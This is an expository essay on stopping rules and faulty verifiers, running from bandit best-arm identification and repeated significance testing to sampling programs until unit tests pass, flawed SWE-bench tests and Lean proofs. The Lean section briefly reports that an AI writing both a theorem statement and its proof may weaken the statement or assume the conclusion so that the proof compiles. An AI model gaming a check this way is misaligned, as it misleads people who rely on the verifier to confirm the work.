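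If the developers choose all the versions before looking at any results, they can allow for this by dividing the permitted risk among the versions, as Angluin did with her queries. For 1,000 versions, ln(2/γ) in the formula for held-out data becomes ln(2,000/γ), which raises the number of examples from 738 to 2,120. This correction fails if they use the results to design the next version, because information about the held-out examples then influences the program, even though it never trains on them directly. Angluin's learner avoids the problem by drawing new examples for every query. Developers who can't do that often keep a separate test set and use it only once, after they have made all their choices. If the program fails and they go back to improve it, they need another set to get the same guarantee.

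## Can noisy measurements tell a learner when to stop?

A test set of fixed size is safe but can be wasteful. If one program opens nearly every lock and another opens hardly any, a locksmith doesn't need 738 locks to choose between them. The locksmith could use fewer by checking the results as they come in and stopping once they are clear enough, but this requires a rule for what counts as clear enough.

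Suppose the locksmith has two key-cutting machines, A and B, and wants to keep the better one. Both sometimes cut a key that doesn't turn. Trying a key in its lock shows whether that key works. But the candidates are now "A is better" and "B is better", and trying one key can't confirm either, because the worse machine also cuts good keys.

This is a small case of best-arm identification, a problem named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". Each option is an arm that gives a random reward with an unknown average, and the learner has to find the arm with the highest average. Here a working key gives a reward of 1 and a bad key gives 0.

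Garivier and Kaufmann (2016), in *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*, divide a strategy into a rule for choosing which arm (here, a machine) to try next, a rule for stopping, and a rule for naming an arm at the end. In the fixed-confidence task, the locksmith sets a maximum probability δ of naming the wrong machine, such as 5 percent, and may test as many keys as necessary to meet it. In the fixed-budget task, the locksmith has a set number of keys to test and tries to minimize the probability of a mistake.

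Unlike the fixed-budget task, the fixed-confidence task requires the learner to certify its answer, as Balagopalan, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification*. They proved that a good fixed-confidence method can be converted into a fixed-budget method that needs about as many samples, apart from logarithmic factors. With noisy data, the fixed-confidence task is the closest equivalent to stopping on success, except that the learner stops when its answer is probably right.

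### The likelihood-ratio rule

Garivier and Kaufmann's stopping rule compares two explanations of the results. One is the best explanation in which A is at least as good as B, and the other is the best explanation in which B is at least as good as A. The evidence for A is

Z = ln(probability of the results under the first explanation / probability under the second)

For example, suppose 80 of A's first 100 keys work and 60 of B's first 100 do. If A is better, the true success rates that best fit these results are 80 percent for A and 60 percent for B. If B is at least as good, the best fit is 70 percent for both. The results are about 125 times as probable under the first pair of rates as under the second, so Z = ln 125, or about 4.83.

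The locksmith stops and names A when Z exceeds a threshold that depends on the risk δ and the total number of keys so far, t:

Z > ln(2t/δ)

With δ = 5% and 200 keys, the threshold is ln 8,000, or 8.99, so the locksmith has to continue. If the success rates stay at 80 and 60 percent, the rule stops after slightly more than 200 keys from each machine. Garivier and Kaufmann proved that this threshold keeps the risk of naming the wrong machine to at most δ, however the locksmith divides the keys between the machines. With more than two machines, the threshold is a little higher, and the leading machine has to pass it in a comparison with each of the others.

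### Why small gaps are expensive

If A really is better, each new key multiplies the probability ratio by a roughly constant factor on average, so Z grows in proportion to the number of keys. The factor depends on the gap between the two averages and on the noise. For payoffs that follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and equal numbers of samples from both options, Z grows by about gap²/(8σ²) per sample. Reaching ln(1/δ) therefore takes about

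samples = (8σ²/gap²) × ln(1/δ)

The gap is squared because the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. Detecting a difference half as large requires averages twice as accurate, which takes four times as many samples.

With σ = 0.5 and δ = 5%, the formula gives 150 samples for a gap of 0.2, 600 for a gap of 0.1 and 2,400 for a gap of 0.05. Greater confidence requires far fewer additional samples. Reducing the risk δ from 5% to 0.5% at a gap of 0.2 raises the number only from 150 to 265.

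Garivier and Kaufmann proved that no rule can avoid this need for samples. Their lower bound on the average number of samples has the same form as the formula and approaches it as δ shrinks. Their full method, Track-and-Stop, gets close to the lower bound when δ is small. It uses the results so far to estimate the best way to divide the samples among the options, then follows that division.

Like the perceptron's margin, the gap determines how long the search takes, but the learner doesn't know it. If the locksmith knew that one machine was better by at least ten percentage points, he could fix a sufficient number of keys in advance. *Fast and Regret Optimal Best Arm Identification* (2023) makes the general point that the stopping time cannot be set beforehand without a known lower bound on the gap.

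### What happens at a tie

Now suppose the two machines are equally good, though the locksmith doesn't know it. Take any stopping rule that meets the fixed-confidence requirement whenever one machine is better, however small the gap. At a tie, this rule will probably never stop:

1. Choose a number of keys, n, and consider the probability that the rule stops within n keys and names B. There are only finitely many possible series of n results, and the probability of each is a product of the machines' success and failure rates. The total therefore changes continuously as the rates change.
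2. If A is even slightly better, naming B is a mistake, so this probability is at most δ. Let A's advantage shrink to zero. Because the probability changes continuously, it is still at most δ when the machines are tied.
3. This is true for every n, so the probability that the rule ever names B at a tie is at most δ.
4. The same argument, starting with B slightly better, shows that the probability of ever naming A is also at most δ.

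The rule must name a machine when it stops, so at a tie it stops with probability at most 2δ. With δ = 5%, it runs forever at least 90% of the time. Lowering δ to 1% makes this worse, raising that minimum to 98%.

Garivier and Kaufmann exclude ties by assuming that a single arm is best. Two real machines may never be exactly equal, but the difference can be too small to matter. With a gap of a tenth of a percentage point and σ = 0.5, the formula gives about six million keys. During the test, the locksmith can't tell a tie from a very small gap.

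### Accepting anything close to the best

The locksmith can escape by asking for less. Suppose either machine will do as long as its success rate is no more than five percentage points below the other's. This tolerance, ε, is enough to guarantee a halt. The simplest method is to test n keys from each machine and keep the one with more successes, where

n ≥ (2/ε²) × ln(1/δ)

Hoeffding's result, which also gave the formula for held-out data, then limits the chance of keeping a machine that is more than ε worse to δ. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 5%, the locksmith needs 2,397 keys from each machine and then stops, whether or not the machines are tied. A rule that uses the results as they come in can often stop earlier, as soon as the data rule out the leader being more than five points worse.

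The tie proof doesn't apply to this goal. It relied on a tie, where an arbitrarily small change in the success rates could make either answer wrong. With a tolerance, naming one option is wrong only if the other is more than five points better. A's lead over B would have to change by more than ten points to go from making one answer wrong to making the other wrong, so there is no pair of success rates where an arbitrarily small change could make either answer wrong.

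Jourdan and Réda (2023) note in *An Anytime Algorithm for Good Arm Identification* that choosing the tolerance can be hard. They instead aim to find any option whose average exceeds a set threshold, or to report that none does. This goal suits a user who knows what level is good enough but not what the best option can achieve.

The lower bounds show that the two possible answers can require very different numbers of samples. Suppose there are ten options whose measurements have a standard deviation of 1. If one option is 0.2 above the threshold and the others are below it, the minimum for small δ is about 50 × ln(1/δ) samples, because the learner only needs evidence that one option is good. If all ten are 0.1 below the threshold, the minimum is about 2,000 × ln(1/δ), because the learner has to rule out every option.

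Jourdan and Réda assume that no option lies exactly on the threshold. Without that assumption, the tie problem would return, since an arbitrarily small change could make an option on the threshold good or bad. One solution is to use two thresholds and accept either answer if the best option lies between them.

### Looking at a significance test too often

In an ordinary significance test at the 5 percent level, a difference in the locksmith's results counts as significant if equal machines would produce one at least that large in no more than 5 percent of experiments. This figure assumes that the locksmith tests the data once, after a number of keys chosen beforehand. If the locksmith instead runs the test after every batch and stops at the first significant result, equal machines will appear to differ in more than 5 percent of experiments.

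The statistician Peter Armitage and two colleagues calculated the effect in 1969. The table shows the chance of at least one significant result when there is no real difference and the looks at the data are equally spaced.

| Number of looks | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |
| 100 | 37% |

With no limit on the number of looks, the chance of declaring a false winner rises to 100 percent. The theorem known as the law of the iterated logarithm implies that the measured difference between two equal machines, in standard errors, will eventually exceed any fixed limit. At a tie, repeated testing therefore always halts and names a winner that doesn't exist, which is the opposite of how a valid fixed-confidence rule fails. By symmetry, it names each machine half the time, so if the gap is positive but tiny, it will name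 the worse machine in almost half of all runs.

If the locksmith plans exactly five looks, testing at about the 1.6 percent level each time keeps the total risk at 5 percent. If the number of looks is unlimited, the threshold has to become stricter as the data accumulate. An ordinary test at the 5 percent level stops when Z reaches about 1.92, however many keys the locksmith has tried. Garivier and Kaufmann's threshold is 8.99 after 200 keys and rises by 0.69 each time the number of keys doubles. This limits the total risk over all possible stopping times, much as Angluin's learner limited it by allowing a smaller risk for each new query. If there is a real gap, Z will still eventually exceed the threshold, because Z grows in proportion to the number of keys and the threshold grows only with its logarithm.

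This protection requires more samples. After 100 keys from each machine, the locksmith's Z of 4.83 would have been highly significant in an ordinary test, and a locksmith who had planned to check only at that point could have stopped. Garivier and Kaufmann also tried a lower threshold, ln((ln t + 1)/δ), in simulations. They hadn't proved it safe, but it still seemed more cautious than necessary. With that threshold, the locksmith would stop after about 100 keys from each machine instead of 200.

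### Getting stuck when one option is best

Even with a valid threshold and a single best option, a learner is not guaranteed to halt. The usual definition of correctness limits only the probability of stopping with a wrong answer, so a run that never ends doesn't count as an error. Many methods are also guaranteed to stop by a certain time with probability at least 1 − δ, but that guarantee doesn't cover the remaining runs.

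*Fixing the Loose Brake* (Balagopalan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) examines those runs. One method in the paper, Successive Elimination, samples all remaining options equally and keeps a confidence interval for each option's average. It drops any option whose interval lies entirely below another's, and stops when only one option is left.

Balagopalan and colleagues ran the method 1,000 times on three options with averages of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.9, noise with a standard deviation of 1 and δ = 1%. They cut off any run that hadn't stopped after 30,000 samples. In every run they cut off, the method had already dropped the best option after a series of unlucky samples. The two remaining options had the same average, so there was no better one to find. They expect that many of these runs would never have stopped.

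They also proved that Successive Elimination has a probability of at least order δ¹¹⁸ of running forever on some problem with a single best option. This bound is negligible for δ = 1%, but they attribute its small size to a loose proof, and a much larger share of runs in their simulations did not finish. They proved a stronger result for KL-LUCB, which repeatedly compares the current leader with its closest challenger. KL-LUCB has a constant probability of never stopping on some problem with a single best option.

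Track-and-Stop would have a similar weakness if it relied only on its estimates, so Garivier and Kaufmann make it occasionally sample neglected options. They note that these extra samples rarely help, but without them the method could run forever when the second and third options are equally good.

Other methods avoid the problem in different ways. For LUCB1, a relative of KL-LUCB, there is a proof that the chance of still running after T samples is at most 4δ/T² once T is large enough, so it stops with probability 1. Balagopalan and colleagues wanted this chance to fall exponentially and gave two methods that achieve it:

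- FC-DSH works in phases, each with twice the budget of the last. Every phase starts again with all the options, so bad luck in one phase can't exclude the best option for good.
- BrakeBooster runs an existing method many times and cuts off each run at a set budget. If most runs finish, it takes a majority vote among their answers. Otherwise it tries again with other combinations of budget and number of runs, increasing both over time.

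Both methods still need a single best option, because the tie proof applies to every rule that is correct for all positive gaps. Adding a tolerance to Successive Elimination also prevents endless runs, but Balagopalan and colleagues found that an unlucky run may still last far longer than one would expect from the usual guarantee.

### Policies for tasks that never end

The locksmith sees the result of trying a key at once, but a reinforcement learner may have to wait much longer to see how good an action is. For example, a hospital delivery robot's task has no natural end, so we judge its policy by the average reward per step over the long run. The fixed-confidence task is to find a policy whose average is within ε of the best possible, with probability at least 1 − δ. Because any policy within ε is acceptable, ties don't prevent the learner from halting, but it still has to know how far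 ahead an action's effects can reach.

Researchers measure this in two ways:

- The diameter, D, is the average number of steps needed to travel between the two states, or situations, that are hardest to connect, using the fastest policy for that journey.
- The bias span, H, is the difference in total reward between starting in the best state and starting in the worst, if the robot follows an optimal policy from then on.

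If rewards lie between 0 and 1, H is never larger than D, because a robot in the worst state can travel to the best one, losing at most 1 unit of reward per step. H can be much smaller than D, for example if a remote storeroom is hard to reach but no worse than anywhere else.

Earlier methods for this task needed H, or a similar measure, as an input. *Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge* (Tuynman, Degenne and Kaufmann, 2024) proves that estimating H first can take arbitrarily long, even with a simulator that lets the learner try any action in any state. For any number of samples T and any δ below about 0.9 percent, there is an environment with three states, two actions and H = 1/2 in which finding a tight upper bound on H takes more than T samples on average.

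The reason is another near-tie. The environment has two rival policies, and which one is optimal depends on whether a reward R is below or above 1/2. If R is below 1/2, no state is much worse than another, and H = 1/2. If R is above 1/2, the other policy is optimal, and one state takes a long time to escape. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of escaping at each step, H is about 500. A learner can't bound H tightly without finding out which side of 1/2 R is on, and R can be arbitrarily close to 1/2.

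The learner can still find a good policy. If R is very close to 1/2, both policies are nearly optimal, so it can choose either. Tuynman and colleagues therefore estimate the diameter D instead, which depends only on travel times and not on which policy earns more. Their method finds a value between D and 4D with high probability, then uses it as an upper bound on H. It was the first method for this task that needed no prior knowledge of the environment's complexity. For S states, A actions and a small enough ε, it uses on the order of SAD/ε² samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. It assumes that the robot can get from any state to any other.

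Zurek and Chen (2025) removed the dependence on D for learners with a simulator. Their method, from *Span-Agnostic Optimal Sample Complexity and Oracle Inequalities for Average-Reward RL*, uses the data to compute a lower bound L on the average reward of the policy found so far and an upper bound U on the average reward of any policy. The learner doubles its sample until U − L ≤ ε, then stops. These bounds work like the certificate for the workshop's production plan, except that they hold only with high probability. H still affects how long the gap takes to shrink to ε, but the learner can compute the gap without H.

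### One robot, no resets

A real robot can't jump to an arbitrary state. To learn more about the storeroom, it has to travel there, and every step counts toward the total. Tuynman and colleagues gave a method for this setting too, but the main term in its total grows with D² instead of D. *Average-Reward Policy Identification from a Single Continuing Trajectory* (Wang, October 2026) showed how to avoid the extra factor of D.

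Wang assumes a finite number of states and actions, fixed transition probabilities, and a known table of rewards between 0 and 1. Every state must be reachable from every other. The learner gets one series of steps, with no resets, and isn't given D, H or the number of states an action can lead to.

The procedure works in repeated attempts. In each one, the robot first explores and records how often it tries each action in each state. It then collects new samples in roughly those proportions, so it doesn't spend time trying to reach states it rarely visits. If it can't collect them within a preset number of steps, it abandons the attempt. Otherwise it computes L and U and stops if they are within ε of each other. If they aren't, it starts the next attempt. The limits on exploration and sampling rise over time.

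Wang proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner stops within a certain number of steps and its policy is within ε of the best from every starting state. Apart from constants and logarithms, that number is

start-up cost + SA(H + 1)/ε² + SAD/ε

where the start-up cost is at most SAD². For many environments, including large ones in which each action has at most two possible outcomes, this matches the worst-case cost of learning with a simulator when ε is at most 1/32.

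The number of steps can still be large. With 100 states, four actions, D = 50 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 27 million steps if H = 5 and 207 million if H = 50. At ten steps a second, these would take about one month and eight months respectively, and the constants and logarithms the formula omits could make them take much longer.

The guarantee covers both stopping and correctness, so it is stronger than a guarantee that the learner is right if it stops. But neither is guaranteed in up to a fraction δ of runs, and Wang gives no bound on the average stopping time when the confidence bounds fail. Successive Elimination has a similar guarantee, and some of its runs never end. The proof does not establish whether this can also happen to Wang's learner.

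The assumption that every state is reachable from every other also rules out common accidents. If the robot falls down a flight of stairs and can't get back up, it will never collect the samples it still needs from the floor above. A simulator could put it back at the top, but a learner with a single trajectory would have to stop at a preset limit, such as a number of steps.

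## What happens when the check is sometimes wrong?

The methods in the last section reduce the risk of a wrong answer by collecting more data before they stop. This doesn't work for a procedure that halts at the first yes from a faulty check, because a longer search doesn't make that yes more reliable.

Suppose a procedure draws candidates at random, with repeats allowed, until its test returns yes. Let p be the share of right candidates, a the true positive rate and b the false positive rate. Each try has three possible outcomes:

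- the candidate is right and the test accepts it, with probability pa
- the candidate is wrong and the test accepts it, with probability (1 − p)b
- the test rejects the candidate, and the procedure draws another

The search therefore stops on any given try with probability pa + (1 − p)b, and the accepted candidate is right with probability

chance of being right = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

After a rejection, the next try has the same three probabilities as the first, so the formula is the same whether the search stops on its second try or its millionth.

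The average number of tries, E, follows from the same fact. Every search takes one try, and if the test rejects that candidate, the search needs another E tries on average. So E = 1 + (1 − pa − (1 − p)b) × E, which gives

average number of tries = 1 / (pa + (1 − p)b)

### A lock with false clicks

Suppose our four-wheel lock has a loose spring. It always clicks for the right code, but each try of a wrong code also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a click. The motor picks codes at random and stops at the first click. With p = 0.0001, a = 1 and b = 0.001, the chance of stopping on any try is 0.0001 + 0.9999 × 0.001, or about 0.0011. The motor stops after 909 tries on average, or about 45 minutes, and the code it stops on is right only 9 percent of the time.

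A time limit changes how often the motor stops at a click, but not how reliable the click is. With a limit of 1,000 tries, 33 percent of runs end without a click, 61 percent stop on a wrong code and 6 percent stop on the right one. With a limit of 10,000 tries, almost every run stops at a click, but 91 percent of runs stop on a wrong code.

A check that rejects 99.9 percent of wrong codes sounds reliable. The trouble is that there are 9,999 wrong codes for every right one. We can see this by writing the first formula as odds:

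odds of being right = p/(1 − p) × a/b

The click multiplies the odds that a code is right by 1,000, but those odds start at 1 to 9,999, so they end at about 1 to 10. For a click to be right more often than not, the check would need a false positive rate below about 1 in 10,000, which is the share of codes that are right, so a rarer solution requires a lower false positive rate.

A better generator also helps. If the owner remembers that the code starts with 4 and the motor picks only from those 1,000 codes, p rises to 0.001. The same faulty click then comes after about 500 tries and is right half the time.

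### Checking twice

The owner could also try every code that clicks a second time and stop only if it clicks again. If the loose spring acts independently on each try, a wrong code has a one-in-a-million chance of clicking twice. Putting this value of b into the formulas gives a 99 percent chance of stopping on the right code, after trying an average of about 9,900 codes. The search now takes more than eight hours, but hardly any of that time goes into second checks, because only about eleven codes click on the first try.

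Now suppose the lock has a worn wheel instead of a loose spring, and ten particular wrong codes always click. The false positive rate is still about 1 in 1,000, and the first click is still right about 9 percent of the time. But trying the code again doesn't help, so the motor still stops on one of the eleven codes that click, only one of which is right.

The owner might add a sensor that detects movement of the bolt. Suppose the sensor also accepts ten wrong codes, and the worn wheel causes four of these errors and makes the same four codes click. The motor then stops only on the right code or one of those four. It stops after an average of 2,000 tries and is right 20 percent of the time. This result depends on how often the sensor accepts wrong codes that have already clicked, not on its overall error rate.

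The same applies to software. If one tester has run the leap-year program on every year from 1901 to 2099, a second tester who checked every day in those years would do far more work and still miss the mistake in 2100.

### Missing the right answer

Suppose there are no false clicks, but the microphone detects the click for the right code only 97 percent of the time. A motor that picks codes at random will sometimes try the right code without stopping, but it will eventually try it again. The average number of tries rises from 10,000 to 10,309, which adds about 15 minutes, and the motor still never stops on a wrong code.

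A motor that goes through all the codes only once misses the click in 3 percent of runs and reaches 9999 without finding the right code. So silence at all 10,000 codes no longer proves that no code works. If the misses are independent, going through the list twice reduces the chance of missing the click both times to 0.09 percent. But if the right code makes a sound too low for this microphone to detect, neither another sweep nor any number of random picks will help.

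Missed clicks matter more when there are false ones too. With the loose spring, a motor that sweeps past the right code may stop at a false click later in the list. A motor that picks at random also becomes less reliable, because it makes more tries and each one is another chance for a false click. If the microphone detected only half the clicks for the right code but still picked up every false one, the chance of stopping on the right code would fall from 9 to 5 percent.

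### Sampling programs until one passes

Language models made this kind of search common in programming. A model can write hundreds of different programs for the same task, and the search can stop when one passes its unit tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. Some researchers hoped that a weak model with enough attempts could match a strong one.

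Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested this on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks. They used the original unit tests as the verifier and the much larger test sets of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ to determine whether a program was actually correct. For most models, they used 200 programs per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

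One HumanEval task asks for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote a function that also cut off everything after the decimal point. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers, but it failed a larger set of tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, fewer than 90 percent of the programs that passed the original tests were correct.

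Weaker models produced more of these false positives. For many of these models, a program that passed the original tests was less likely to be right than a single unchecked program from GPT-4o, one of the strongest models at the time. Even unlimited sampling couldn't bring them up to GPT-4o's accuracy, because it doesn't change the chance that an accepted program is right.

Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worthwhile if a wrong program does harm. They gave a right program a value of 1, subtracted up to 8 for a wrong one, and counted a task without an accepted program as 0. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in this comparison, even if the computing was free. With a high enough penalty, it was best not to try at all.

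The limit is finite because the easy tasks in a collection drop out early. Later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where right programs are rare, so an accepted program is less likely to be right. For any single task, that likelihood doesn't change with the number of attempts.

We can see the effect in a simplified model of their results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. In this version, 58 percent of tasks are easy, and the model gets them right 87 percent of the time. The other 42 percent are hard, and it gets them right 13 percent of the time. The tests accept every right program and a quarter of the wrong ones. An accepted program is then right 96 percent of the time on an easy task, but only 37 percent on a hard one. For 100 tasks, the averages are:

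| Attempt | Tasks still open | Right programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 55.9 | 11.0 |
| 2 | 33.1 | 8.5 | 6.1 |
| 3 | 18.4 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 11.7 | 1.6 | 2.5 |

If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, the best limit is two attempts, because on the third the check accepts more wrong programs than right ones. If the harm is twice the benefit, one attempt is best. If it is ten times the benefit, even the first attempt does more harm than good.

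Sampling more programs can raise the small model's success rate from 56 percent toward a limit of 72 percent, so even with unlimited attempts it can never match a model that gets 75 percent right on the first attempt.

The percentages in this experiment come from models that newer ones have long surpassed, and from simple tasks with tests written by people. The best number of attempts also varied considerably between models when the penalty for errors was low. The ceiling is more general, because it follows from the first formula whenever the test accepts some wrong candidates. Stroebl and colleagues may have underestimated the problem, since they counted any program that passed the larger set of tests as correct.

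### Sharing a budget among many problems

We can change the order of the attempts instead of setting a limit for each task. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to share a budget among many problems. In solve-to-completion, a model keeps trying one problem until the verifier accepts an answer, then moves to the next. In Reset-and-Discard, it tries every problem once, discards those with an accepted answer, and starts another round with the rest.

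With a perfect verifier, solve-to-completion can use most of its budget on a single hard problem. Reset-and-Discard solves the easy problems first, without needing them to be identified in advance. To test whether this advantage holds with a faulty verifier, Meir and colleagues simulated different error rates on saved answers from Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the results for 1,319 school mathematics problems. A problem counts as solved only if the accepted answer was correct, and the budget is the average number of attempts per problem.

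| False positive rate | False negative rate | Solve-to-completion, budget of 1 | Reset-and-Discard, budget of 1 | Solve-to-completion, budget of 3 | Reset-and-Discard, budget of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 33.6% | 81.3% | 98.3% | 99.0% |
| 2% | 10% | 41.5% | 73.2% | 97.3% | 97.3% |
| 8% | 15% | 52.1% | 69.2% | 94.4% | 94.4% |
| 25% | 5% | 67.5% | 77.3% | 90.3% | 90.3% |

Reset-and-Discard is well ahead on the small budget, but with a faulty verifier both methods end at the same level. That level falls as the false positive rate rises, because both methods drop a problem for good once the verifier accepts a wrong answer. It was much lower on harder multiple-choice questions, where both methods stopped improving at 63.1 percent with a false positive rate of 25 percent. With a perfect verifier, Reset-and-Discard reached 87.0 percent on a budget of five attempts per question.

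The worst verifier in the table doubled the score of solve-to-completion on the small budget, from 33.6 to 67.5 percent. It accepted wrong answers to hard problems, which let the model move on to easier ones. This looks like an improvement only because the score has no penalty for wrong answers. Someone penalized for them, as in the experiment by Stroebl and colleagues, might prefer the slower search.

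Meir and colleagues proved that trying the problems in rounds is the best way to order independent attempts as long as the false negative and false positive rates add up to less than 1. This is equivalent to a > b, meaning the test accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. (The difference a − b is called Youden's index.) A rejection is then evidence that the problem is hard, so it is better to try a problem with fewer rejections next. If a and b were equal, a rejection would provide no information about the problem, and the order wouldn't matter.

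### Tests that reject working code

The experiments so far mainly concern false positives. Stroebl and colleagues considered false negatives less of a problem, because a model can generate more samples until the verifier accepts a correct one. They acknowledged that a verifier might reject every correct solution to a task, but said it was unclear whether this happens in practice.

A widely used coding benchmark has since provided evidence that it can come close. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks from real software projects. A model gets a problem description and the project's code, and must change the code to pass tests it can't see. Most of these tests come from the programmers who originally fixed the problem.

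In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company reports an audit of 138 tasks that one of its models, o3, hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 percent of them:

- In 35.5 percent, the tests demanded details that a right solution didn't need. For example, one test file loaded a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned. A program that solved the problem without a function of that name failed.
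- In 18.8 percent, the tests covered features outside the description. In one case the original programmers had fixed three problems at once, and the description given to the model mentioned only one. Models often fixed that one and then failed the tests for the other two.
- The remaining 5.1 percent had other flaws.

A model that stopped only when such tests passed would reject its own correct work and keep going. More samples would help only if one happened to include the missing name or fix problems nobody had described.

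OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's staff considered almost impossible to solve from the descriptions, and one reason was that models had seen material about the projects in training. On one of these tasks, GPT-5.2's written reasoning referred to a parameter that the tests required but the description didn't. A model that passes such a task may therefore have remembered the project rather than worked out a solution.

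OpenAI audited 138 tasks that a model often failed, not a random sample, so the audit doesn't show that 59.4 percent of the whole benchmark is flawed. The flawed tasks it found make up about 16 percent of all 500, and OpenAI didn't audit the other 362. Choosing tasks this way also made false negatives much easier to find than false positives, because models seldom fail a test that is lax enough to pass wrong code, and tasks with such tests will rarely appear in the sample.

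OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best pass rate rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. It withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30 percent of the 731 public tasks were broken. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of these broken, and a separate review by software engineers found 249 broken tasks.

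This audit also looked for tests that let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers chose this as the most common flaw for 9.4 percent of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks, compared with 4.1 percent in the review by agents. The two reviews disagreed more about this flaw than about any other. This is unsurprising, because reviewers can investigate a failure, but to find a false positive they have to notice what the tests don't check.

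OpenAI isn't a neutral judge of benchmarks that rank its own products, but the tasks are public, so anyone can check examples such as "get_annotation".

### Proof checkers

Mathematics has a stricter check in proof checkers such as Lean. Apart from bugs in the checker, Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic and the stated assumptions. Stroebl and colleagues therefore call a proof checker an "oracle" verifier, meaning one without false positives.

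But the formal statement that Lean checks can be mistaken, just like a program's specification. In Lean, for example, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0. Suppose a mathematician wants to prove that g(n) is never smaller than h(n), where both are natural numbers, and enters this as

g(n) − h(n) ≥ 0

Lean will accept a one-line proof whatever g and h are, because no natural number is below 0. The proof is valid, but it doesn't answer the mathematician's question, so Lean's acceptance is a false positive for the original goal.

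Contradictory assumptions have a similar effect. "Every four-digit code greater than 9999 opens the lock" is true because no such codes exist, but it doesn't help anyone open the lock.

A program that writes both the statement and its proof may also change the statement to make it easier to prove, or add the conclusion as an assumption. In *Updates*, the blogger gasstationmanager (2026) warns people new to Lean against trusting an AI-written proof just because it compiles. The blogger suggests keeping the theorem statements in separate files and using other tools to check that the finished proofs match them. This prevents unnoticed changes to the statement, but a person still has to judge whether the original statement was right.

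noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) describes a 249-page document that OpenAI published in August 2026, with a formal proof for each of its ten results. Readers who trust Lean can concentrate on the formal statements and definitions instead of following every argument, which is usually much less work.

In its next large release, on 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that it had tested on about 4,000 problems. About 42 percent of the main results had a formal proof in Lean, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*.

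OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more. The mathematician Alex Townsend wasn't surprised that one error had spread to several manuscripts, and thought OpenAI should have announced the results with Lean proofs first. Lean would reject any proof step that contained a sign error.

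Lean also can't determine whether a theorem is new or worth proving. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty of the manuscripts in his field. He considered seven relevant, and only one had a formal proof.

For results without a Lean proof, readers rely on human and automated reviewers, who sometimes accept wrong proofs and sometimes reject correct ones. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be right or repairable, but he expected some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems its model had failed to solve, as Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports.

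The first formula shows why the failures matter even to someone interested only in the successes. Suppose reviewers accept every right proof and 5 percent of wrong ones. If half of the model's proofs are right, 95 percent of those that pass review will be right. If only one in ten is right, nearly a third of those that pass will be wrong.

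## How does reinforcement learning work with a reward that says only yes or no?

A check that accepts some wrong answers is a poor signal for when to stop, but it may still be good enough to learn from. A search that stops at the first yes relies on a single result, while a reinforcement learner uses many results to adjust its policy so that right answers become more common. But if the reward is only 1 or 0, each result gives the learner very little information.

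### What one bit costs

Identifying one code out of 10,000 takes about 13.3 bits of information, which 14 well-chosen yes-or-no questions could supply. A first guess, such as "Is it 0000?", supplies only about 0.0015 bits on average, because the answer is almost certainly no.

Now suppose each wheel clicks when it reaches its correct digit. The motor can set the wheels one at a time, with at most ten tries each, so it needs at most 40 tries instead of 10,000, or two minutes instead of more than eight hours. If the owner can also hear which wheel clicked, the motor can turn all four wheels together and needs at most ten tries.

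W. Ross Ashby made the same comparison with wheels that stop at random on A or B and must all show A. With 1,000 wheels and an even chance of either letter, spinning all of them until they all show A at once takes about 10³⁰¹ spins on average. Spinning one wheel until it shows A, then moving on to the next, takes about 2,000 spins. Spinning all the wheels together, then respinning only those that don't yet show A, takes about eleven rounds.

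These savings require feedback on parts of the solution. McCarthy found that his own search procedure lacked such a measure of partial success. Minsky called the general idea of using this feedback the progress principle in *Problem Solving*, another chapter of *The Society of Mind*. He warned that recognising progress on a hard problem may be almost as difficult as solving it. For example, a program that passes nine of its ten tests may be one character away from correct, or it may need a different approach.

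### Which steps deserve the credit?

Often the only feedback comes at the end of a task. A chess player makes dozens of moves and then wins or loses, and the result doesn't show which moves were good. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Minsky called this the credit-assignment problem. He quoted Allen Newell, another founder of the field, who doubted that "win, lose or draw" gave a program enough information to learn anything in the time available.

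One of Minsky's examples was a machine by R. M. Friedberg, designed to learn programming. It generated random programs of 64 instructions. Whenever a program worked, the machine made each of the program's instructions more likely to appear in the same place again. It solved only extremely simple problems and took about 1,000 times as long as pure chance would have. Minsky thought that credit should go to groups of instructions that work together, because a single instruction does little on its own.

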